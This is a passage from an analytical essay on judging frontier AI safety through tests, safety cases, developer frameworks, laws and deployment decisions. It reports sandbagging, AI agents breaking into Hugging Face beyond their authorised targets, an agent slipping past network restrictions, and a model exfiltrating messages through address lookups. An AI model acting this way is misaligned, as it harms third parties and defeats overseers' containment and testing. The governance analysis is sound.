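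Capability tests have a version of the same problem, called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. By late 2025, AISI had confirmed that models could sandbag when told to, but had found no case of a model doing so without instructions during a test. If models started doing so, a developer might wrongly conclude that a model was too weak to need strong safeguards.

### Developers who train towards the test

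A developer can also improve a test result by training the model on similar tasks. If a regulator uses one hacking simulation to judge whether models stay within their instructions, developers have a strong reason to train their next models on similar simulations. Those models may then learn to behave well in general, or only in situations that resemble the test.

Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and how one of them related to the training and to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. AISI's results support that caution. Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test that OpenAI built after the break-in, but it often did so in AISI's simulation, which also drew on that incident.

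One reply is that a safety rule should encourage training towards a test, provided that the test covers the behaviour that matters. For example, it is good that learner drivers practise emergency stops for their driving test. If Astra had learned never to attack outside targets by practising on AISI's scenarios, it would be safer in similar situations. This argument is weaker for catastrophes, because nobody can list in advance all the situations that might lead to one. AISI describes how to find failures that earlier models never showed as an urgent and open technical question.

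Testers can reduce the problem by keeping their tasks secret, as METR mostly does, and by writing new ones after a model's training has finished. They would need to keep some old tasks to compare results from year to year. The tester should also be independent of the developer, because a developer that ran its own tests would have access to the secret tasks.

None of the three state laws requires a particular test, so developers have no official test to train towards. But each company can choose tests on which its models do well, and evaluators have no common result for comparing the companies' models. A law could require developers to give an outside tester access to each new model, with and without its safeguards, and let the tester choose the tasks.

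## Judging safety cases, developer frameworks and laws by their documents

Deciding whether a model is safe enough to train or release takes both test results and an argument based on them, which is usually set out in a document. Evaluators can read safety cases, developer frameworks and laws before anything goes wrong, so these texts are the easiest evidence to obtain.

Documents are much better evidence of what is missing than of what works. A careful reader can establish from a law's wording alone that it doesn't require developers to report stolen model weights. But a statement in a company's framework that it monitors its models isn't enough to establish that it does.

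### Testing a safety case

Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot reach the internet during training. As evidence, it cites a two-week test in which a team of attackers, including the company's strongest existing models, tried to break out and failed. The details of this example are invented, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes attacks of this kind on the company's own training systems.

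An assessor would first ask what "reach" means in the claim. A model that can't open a web page may still be able to send a few characters to an outside server by looking up a website's address. If the claim doesn't cover such lookups, the model may be able to get a message out even if the evidence is sound.

To test the argument, the assessor assumes all the evidence is true and looks for a way the claim could still be false. Safety engineers call such a possibility a defeater. One defeater here is that the new model may become better at breaking out than any of the attackers. The developer would have to answer it, perhaps by pausing training at intervals and letting the partly trained model join the attack.

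The evidence needs a different kind of check, because a team that attacks a system and finds no vulnerabilities may not be good at finding them. The assessor could secretly add ten vulnerabilities to a copy of the system and see how many the team discovers. If it misses three, its failure to find any in the real system is much less reassuring.

A safety case can pass each check separately and still be weak overall. If it depends on five independent assumptions, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. With ten such assumptions, it is about 60 percent. A longer safety case can therefore look more thorough but be less likely to be right, because it may depend on more assumptions.

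HSE's assessors asked offshore operators questions like these and could refuse a safety case until they got an answer. People outside an AI company can usually test only the claim and the argument. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses when an assumption stops being true.

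### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an official review, reported in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. He thought the people involved had treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying. When BAE Systems presented its part of the work as finished, it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified.

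The case did consider a fire in the part of the aircraft where this one probably started. It rated a fuel leak there as improbable, which meant once or twice in the life of the fleet. An RAF inquiry later found that the fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year. A reader could have discovered this mistake by comparing the rating with the maintenance records, but not from the safety case alone.

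Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He therefore recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having the people who operate the equipment write them. One disaster can't show how often safety cases are this bad, because investigators examined this one only after the aircraft had crashed. But it does show that a manufacturer, a customer and an independent adviser can all let a bad case through.

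### Where AI safety cases depart from established practice

The Nimrod's safety case was written decades after the aircraft was designed. AI safety cases also tend to come late. Feakins and colleagues criticise this in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and describe several other departures from normal safety engineering practice.

A safety case normally begins with hazards, the potential sources of harm. An influential proposal for AI safety cases considers only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal would then count as hazardous from the start, or only once someone could foresee thousands of deaths. Engineers in other industries would enter the problem in a hazard log as soon as they found it, and record what they did about it.

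The three authors also object to dividing the work into separate cases, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They also reject a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit one system in one setting, and a fixed standard would bring back the prescriptive rules that safety cases replaced.

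Their own example covers both help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For weapons, the reasoning starts with the training data, which contain dangerous knowledge and are too large to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An assessor could dispute any of these steps. For instance, since AISI succeeded in filtering the training data of protein models, an assessor could ask how much cleaning the developer tried, although chatbots need far broader data.

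The hardest step is deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers commonly combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but human extinction is so severe that even a tiny probability of it seems intolerable. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop adding safeguards when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This gives developers a procedure, but they would still need to estimate how much risk each safeguard removes, and nobody can yet do that reliably for AI catastrophes.

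Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are a good idea. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt argues that they have bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case gives some support to each side. It came far too late, which fits their view of what a proper safety case requires. But the people who wrote it also assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and a document meant to argue for safety may encourage that assumption. The paper's argument for borrowing from older industries also depends on safety cases having worked there, and the offshore evidence for that is modest.

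### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

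A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in more detail. The safety case would cover training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring it. A colleague would then look for flaws in the argument and estimate the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The run would pause automatically if staff failed to answer a priority alert in time.

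This partly answers the objection that AI safety cases come too late, because the argument would have to hold while the model was still changing. The dissent report is a sensible guard against assuming that a system is safe anyway. But the dissenter and the people with vetoes would all work for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines would also give auditors enough access to check the case, which could help a great deal if the auditors were independent and could publish their findings.

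In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or use. An outsider would need to see some of those cases, and the dissents, to judge whether the reviewers had asked difficult questions.

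### Scoring developers' frameworks

Companies publish their frameworks, which makes them easier to compare than safety cases. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria belong to four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions.

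Each criterion has a checklist, and each company gets a score on each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a vague one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked the scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 judgements, which covered 12 companies and 65 criteria.

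| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
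| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that matched the best commitment made by any of the 12 companies on each criterion. It would score three times the median. Since at least one company has already made each of these commitments, it is harder for the others to claim that making them is impossible. But a company far from the frontier may find it easy to promise something it will never have to do. Companies outside the leading five have the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

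The study's zero scores are more informative than its high scores, because the researchers measured whether a commitment existed, not whether it was any good. A company could score well for having a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high for any model to reach. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, and nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

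Rankings depend heavily on what the scorer counts. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that also covers work outside the frameworks, such as safety research. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

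A scorer also has to choose which document to read. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European law, while its older Preparedness Framework continued to describe practices that go further. The newer document covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases. Anthropic also has two documents, and Stelling and colleagues scored the more comprehensive one. A grade for a company's best document may overstate what a regulator can enforce.

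### When a company loosens its framework

Some companies have weakened their frameworks when revising them. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to letting outside experts test its safeguards. The August 2025 version said only that xAI "may" give such experts fuller copies of its publications. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

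The third version of Google DeepMind's framework added a provision that lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. If every company did this, each could justify its releases by pointing to the others' while the total risk rose. Neither company explained its changes clearly enough for outsiders to tell whether it had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

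Anthropic made a bigger change and explained it at length. The company had promised in its earlier policy not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone. The new policy also commits the company to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Outsiders could learn more from these than from a promise the company had never had to keep.

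Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic gave this one up as competition tightened. If every developer will pause only when it is well ahead, at most one can meet that condition at a time. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he found the change understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

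Anthropic may be right about the effect of one company stopping, since its rivals would probably have continued. But the critics are right that the policy is now a weaker basis for predicting what Anthropic will do. Stelling and colleagues treat Anthropic's public explanation as better practice than silent changes. The explanation does let people dispute the reasoning, although it doesn't restore the commitment.

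Scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34 percent, the highest in the study, is for a policy it has since replaced. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). To follow frameworks over time, evaluators have to score each new version by the same rules.

### Scoring national laws

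*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) proposes applying the same approach to governments. It scores all of a country's AI policies together, including laws, strategies, budgets and official guidance, on 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, people's rights, and social and economic benefit. Each criterion has several parts, which evaluators score from 1 to 5. A 1 means that a defined search did not find the provision, and a 5 means that the provision specifies who must do what.

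Evaluators first set a cutoff date and list every document they will consider, so that they can't add a favourable one after seeing a poor result. They must cite the provision behind each score. If they can't tell whether a provision exists, they leave the item unscored instead of giving it a 1, because the provision may be in a document that hasn't been translated.

The overall score is a weighted average:

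overall score = sum of (category weight × criterion weight × part weight × score)

By default, each category counts for 20 percent of the overall score, and the criteria within a category share its weight equally. Safety has five criteria, so "red teaming and auditing" counts for 4 percent, as much as "economic growth". A country that went from no provisions on testing to comprehensive ones would raise its overall score by only 0.16 points, the same gain it would get from writing a detailed growth programme. The paper acknowledges this and advises readers to look at the category scores first.

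Prabhakar and colleagues give one worked example, on legal force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5 because they are binding statutes, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would get a 2. Prabhakar and colleagues stress that this score measures only legal force. Singapore's guidance may describe a practice more clearly than a vague statute does, and companies may follow it.

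The paper doesn't publish complete scores for any country. It also doesn't show whether two evaluators would give the same law the same score, or whether countries with high scores enforce their rules or have fewer accidents. The method excludes state and provincial laws unless the evaluator chooses to include them, so a default score for the United States would ignore the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

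California's SB 53 also shows how a good score could mislead. The law specifies what developers must report, to whom and by when, so it might score well on incident reporting. But according to a state official, it did not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) used public information to score 24 countries on 22 indicators of how well they had prepared for frontier AI risks. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at testing models and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Like the framework scores, these findings are most useful as a list of what a government hasn't set up. They don't show whether existing arrangements work, since a country with an office for incident reports may still receive none.

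### Comparing statements with what happened

A stronger test of a document is whether its statements turn out to be true. The Nimrod safety case would have failed this test years before the crash, because it rated leaks as improbable while mechanics were recording dozens a year.

AI developers' safety cases, risk reports and system cards (published reports on a model's tests and safeguards) contain many statements that someone could check later. These include promises, forecasts, and claims about how a safeguard or model works. Outside testers also make forecasts.

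The table gives five examples. The two about OpenAI's August safeguards come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

| Statement | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's framework promised to share the results of its model tests | xAI released Grok 4 without a model card | Not kept at release |
| OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was tightening network restrictions on its research systems | In September an agent slipped through a gap and queried a public chatbot | A failure of containment, although OpenAI had not said the work was complete |
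| AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy test | Two models had solved it by 1 December | Wrong, although a configuration mistake helped the models |
| OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions | Astra attacked outside software more often in AISI's simulation | Unresolved, because the claim was about average behaviour |
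| OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its systems finding a concern | Only the company's logs would show this | Outsiders can't check |

These examples are not a fair sample, since failures get more attention than promises that companies keep. A proper study would collect every checkable statement in a document when the document is published, and decide in advance what would count as success.

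It would also have to treat each result fairly, which can be difficult. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its monitoring had focused on models in internal use and on frontier training runs, which it had "considered the highest-risk" work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in a security evaluation, which was neither, so at first sight OpenAI had misjudged where the danger was.

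In its defence, the riskiest activity need not cause the next accident. Monitoring also prevents incidents where it is used, so the remaining ones will tend to occur elsewhere. Internal use was also risky. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured, and that OpenAI had paused access to it.

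A rough calculation shows how much the break-in should count against OpenAI's judgement. Suppose the work it focused on carried 80 percent of the risk if its judgement was right and 50 percent if it was wrong, and that monitoring prevented half of the incidents in that work. The chance that a given incident came from other work would then be 20/(40 + 20), or 33 percent, if OpenAI was right, and 50/(25 + 50), or 67 percent, if it was wrong. Since the break-in came from other work, it is twice as likely if OpenAI was wrong. An evaluator who began with even odds should therefore think there is only a 67 percent chance that OpenAI misjudged the risks.

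OpenAI also described its priorities only after the break-in, so nobody could have recorded them beforehand as a forecast. The clearest criticism is the narrower one that OpenAI had given less attention to an activity that turned out to be dangerous. According to Help Net Security, it has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This suggests that OpenAI accepts the criticism.

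### How many statements a fair judgement needs

A company is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the things it calls 90 percent likely come true. Checking this is a better test of overconfidence than finding a single wrong statement, because someone who is 90 percent sure should be wrong one time in ten.

The number of statements an evaluator needs depends on how large an error they want to detect. The figures below are for a test that allows a 5 percent chance of wrongly calling a well-calibrated company overconfident and has at least an 80 percent chance of identifying an overconfident one.

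| The company's stated confidence | How often it is really right | Statements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 80 percent | 27 |
| 95 percent | 90 percent | About 160 |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | About 300 |

In the first row, for example, a well-calibrated company would typically get one or two of 27 statements wrong. It would get four or more wrong less than 5 percent of the time, so an evaluator could reasonably call a company with that many mistakes overconfident.

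The last row is the most relevant to catastrophes, where a safety case might have to show that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 1,000. If a company released six frontier models a year and made one such statement about each, it would take 50 years to make 300 statements. Pooling statements from several companies would be faster, but it would measure the industry as a whole and could hide one reckless developer among careful ones.

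These totals assume that the statements are independent. If twenty claims in one system card all depend on the same test, a single flaw could make them all false, and together they provide little more information than one claim. Evaluators need statements about different models, safeguards and periods.

For now, the main obstacle is that developers rarely attach probabilities to their claims. None of the 12 companies studied by Stelling and colleagues published probabilities for the ways it thought a disaster could happen. An evaluator can find out whether a claim such as "the safeguards are adequate" turned out to be wrong, but can't tell whether the company was 60 or 99 percent sure of it.

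Companies could build a useful record much sooner by making frequent forecasts about ordinary events. Every week, a developer might state how likely it is that hired attackers will get past a new filter within 20 hours, or that a model will try to leave its test environment during a training run. Three forecasts a week would produce more than 150 results within a year. Bad forecasts about these events would be a strong reason to doubt that the company can judge the chance of a catastrophe, though good ones would not prove that it can.

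Publishing precise forecasts exposes a company to criticism that its vaguer rivals avoid, because nobody can prove that "appropriate safeguards" were absent. Evaluators can reduce this unfairness by reporting how many of each company's safety statements were specific enough to check and how many of those came true.

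## Tracing deployment decisions to rules and frameworks

When a company delays, restricts or cancels a model, the decision usually has a date and a stated reason. Evaluators can study such decisions without waiting for a catastrophe. They can ask whether the company would have done the same thing at the same time if a given rule hadn't existed. A rule can matter even if it doesn't reverse a decision, for example by leading a company to add a safeguard a year earlier than planned.

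HSE could trace some offshore improvements to an assessor's written concern about a particular lifeboat route or mooring line. American AI developers don't receive such notes before a release, so evaluators have to infer what caused a deployment decision from the evidence it left, a method social scientists call process tracing.

### Four tests of a cause

BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing*, a guide for evaluators of public programmes, describes four tests for judging a piece of evidence. If a town passes a noise bylaw and a pub starts closing its garden at ten o'clock instead of midnight, the tests help to decide whether the bylaw was the reason. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) offers a framework for applying process tracing more rigorously.

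Straw-in-the-wind evidence slightly supports an explanation. For example, if the landlord is known for obeying rules, the bylaw is a little more likely to be the reason.

A hoop test rules out any explanation that fails it. If the landlord changed the hours because of the bylaw, he must have heard about the bylaw before he changed them. But passing this test proves little, because everyone in town had heard about the bylaw.

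A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation. An example would be a message in which the landlord tells his staff he would keep the garden open until midnight if the bylaw allowed it. Few landlords would write this down, so not finding such a message does little to weaken the explanation.

Doubly decisive evidence supports one explanation and rules out the others. For example, the pub might have a second garden just across the town boundary, where the bylaw doesn't apply. If that garden stayed open until midnight, and the first went back to closing at midnight as soon as a court suspended the bylaw, the evidence would support the bylaw as the cause and rule out a staff shortage, which would have affected both gardens. BetterEvaluation warns that evaluators rarely find evidence this good.

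The tests differ in how likely the evidence would be if the rule mattered and how likely it would be if the rule did not. The table uses invented figures and assumes the evaluator starts with even odds that the rule mattered.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the rule mattered | Chance if it did not | Probability that the rule mattered, if the evidence turns up | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
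| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

How strongly a document supports the claim that a rule affected a deployment decision can depend on who wrote it and when. A private memo written before the decision that names the clause requiring it could be strong evidence. A press release from the week after the decision is much weaker, because a company might credit its safety policy whatever the real reason was. If the chance of such a press release is 40 percent when the rule mattered and 30 percent when it didn't, finding one raises the probability that the rule mattered from 50 percent to only 57 percent.

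The *2019 Addendum* (2019) to Collier's article adopts a point by the political scientist Zaks, who showed that rival explanations can both be true. A company may restrict a model because its framework requires it and because its lawyers fear a lawsuit. The lawyers may even fear the lawsuit because the company published the framework. An evaluator then has to ask how much the framework added to the other reasons.

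### Five decisions to hold back

The table covers five cases in which a developer added safeguards, limited access or stopped work. OpenAI's two training pauses count as one case but have separate rows, because the evidence about them differs.

| Decision | Reason given | Rule that may have applied | Rival explanations | Link to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards | It had not determined whether the model needed them | Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required them in case of doubt | Reputation; concern about bioweapons with or without a policy | Fairly strong |
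| April 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | The model's hacking ability | Its revised policy, but no clause is known to have required the limit | Liability for attacks by customers; cost of running the model | Not established |
| August to September 2026: OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's cyber features | The model's Critical rating | Preparedness Framework, highest cyber level | The Hugging Face break-in; state investigations | Moderate |
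| August 2026: OpenAI slows development and pauses some training | An overhaul of its research and training systems | Possibly the same cyber level | Demands from 15 states; a planned share sale; fear of another break-in | Weak |
| September 2026: OpenAI pauses training again | An agent had got past network restrictions | No clause is known to have required it | Investigations; security | Weak |
| September 2026: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Possibly the "loss of control" part of its Frontier Governance Framework | Liability; a better model nearly ready | Weak |

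OpenAI's limits on Astra fit its framework well. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company gave Astra its highest cyber rating, which means a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. The company then kept the most powerful cyber features from ordinary users. That passes a hoop test, but the rating and the limits may have had the same cause. A company without any framework might also have been alarmed by such a model, particularly if its own agents had broken into another company a few weeks earlier, as OpenAI's had.

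This difficulty is greater with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to take over the simulated company network in AISI's tests. Anthropic had an obvious reason to keep a model this skilled at hacking from the general public, regardless of its policy. It had also loosened that policy in February 2026 by dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. To credit the policy with limiting the release, an evaluator would need evidence that Anthropic had planned a wider one and abandoned it because of a particular clause.

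The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks more costly, because OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. In a headline, thezvi called the model "insufficiently aligned", and a company that gives up a planned product for that reason is doing what safety rules call for. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. If managers already knew in September that a better model was coming, they may have given up only a few weeks of sales.

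Even if a rule did stop the release of GPT-6.1, that rule may not have been an AI law. OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general when it restructured as a for-profit company in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, the agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If that committee stopped the release, the decision should be attributed to the restructuring agreement rather than to SB 53.

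Claude Opus 4 and the August pause are the most instructive of these decisions. The Claude Opus 4 decision shows how much an evaluator can learn from a company's own documents. The August pause came in the same month as several pressures, so its timing proves little about what caused it.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into levels. Anthropic says all its earlier models had Level 2 protection, which included training the models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defending their weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft, enough to resist sophisticated non-government attackers.

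The policy required Level 3 if a model reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed Level 3, so the second condition applied.

The clause required Anthropic to add the safeguards before it knew whether they were necessary, and Anthropic did. This is the best evidence that the policy affected the decision. Without the clause, Anthropic could have waited until it had formed an opinion of the danger. It might have been just as cautious anyway, but its explanation matches the wording of the policy more closely than a general concern for safety would predict.

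Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time as Opus 4, but under Level 2. The two models had the same managers and lawyers and received the same press attention, so a general wish to look responsible would not explain why only Opus 4 got the stricter safeguards. The comparison is not decisive, because the models themselves differed. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a *Time* report that testers had found Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. Even without a policy, a company that cared about bioweapons might have given more protection to the more dangerous model.

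A rough calculation shows why the link is rated "fairly strong" in the table. Suppose that if the policy mattered, there was a 70 percent chance that Anthropic would both treat the two models differently and protect Opus 4 before confirming the danger. Suppose the chance was 20 percent if the policy didn't matter. The evidence is then 3.5 times as likely if the policy mattered, so an evaluator who started at even odds would become 78 percent confident that it did. Someone who thinks Anthropic is very cautious by nature would choose a higher figure than 20 percent and end up less convinced.

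The policy may have had its largest effect before anyone made a decision about Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company started to put Level 3 in place when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need the protections, because it expected that a model in the near future might. By May 2025 the company had already done much of the work, so switching the safeguards on took relatively little extra effort. An evaluator would therefore learn more from the earlier decision to build them, and would want the budgets and staff plans from that time.

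Opus 4 came out four months before SB 53 became law. The case is therefore evidence that a voluntary framework can affect a release, but it provides no evidence about whether a law can.

### OpenAI's August pause

On 3 August 2026, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI after its agents had broken into Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). The states also told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the break-in (Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). About two weeks later, OpenAI said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) described the company as preparing to sell shares to the public.

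At least four explanations pass the hoop test of timing, so an evaluator could tell a convincing story about whichever one they favoured. The states' letter came before the pause. OpenAI was preparing for its share sale, and another break-in could have frightened investors. Its engineers had good reason to fix the systems that had failed. Its models were reaching the Critical cyber level of its Preparedness Framework, as eWeek reported that month.

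The scope of the pause is weak evidence that the letter was not the only reason for it. The states had told OpenAI to stop a particular kind of testing, but the company also slowed its training, when a narrower pause would have been enough. Constantin reported on 24 August that OpenAI had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. This is weak evidence that the company was trying to repair its relations with officials, though it may also have changed its mind about the law.

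OpenAI's conduct before the break-in is better evidence. The company detected irregular activity in May, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The Preparedness Framework already existed, but OpenAI announced no comparable pause. By August, the public knew about the break-in and 15 states were demanding answers. This difference suggests that the break-in and the reaction to it mattered more than the framework.

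"Ignored" and "missed" imply different failures, however. If managers knew that agents had escaped but continued anyway, the framework was too weak to stop them. If staff never noticed the escapes, the monitoring failed and nobody had a chance to apply the framework. No court has tested the allegation, and the models had become more capable between May and August, but the case for crediting the framework with the pause is still weak.

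The claim that a California subpoena caused OpenAI's September pause fails a hoop test, because the pause came first. OpenAI had announced it by 25 September, and the state served the subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 29 September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). The timing does not rule out the state's formal investigation as a cause, since that had opened in August. OpenAI could have expected a subpoena and acted before it arrived, just as offshore operators prepared for safety case rules that were not yet in force.

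### Releases that a rule did not stop

An evaluator also needs cases in which a rule seemed to require restraint but the company went ahead anyway. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has alleged several such cases at OpenAI.

The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, a little over a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model to reach the "high" cyber level in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

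OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for extended periods. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also said that its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, but it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

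OpenAI may be right about what the clause was supposed to mean, and its explanation is more credible because it came with the release, before the complaint. But the clause did not lead OpenAI to add these safeguards under either reading, because either it allowed the release without them or OpenAI broke it. The framework did lead OpenAI to publish a cyber rating that outsiders could use to challenge the release.

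The second set of allegations concerns missing assessments. Forlini reports that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In each category the model gets a tier from one to three, and each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September.

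OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face break-in had made most prominent.

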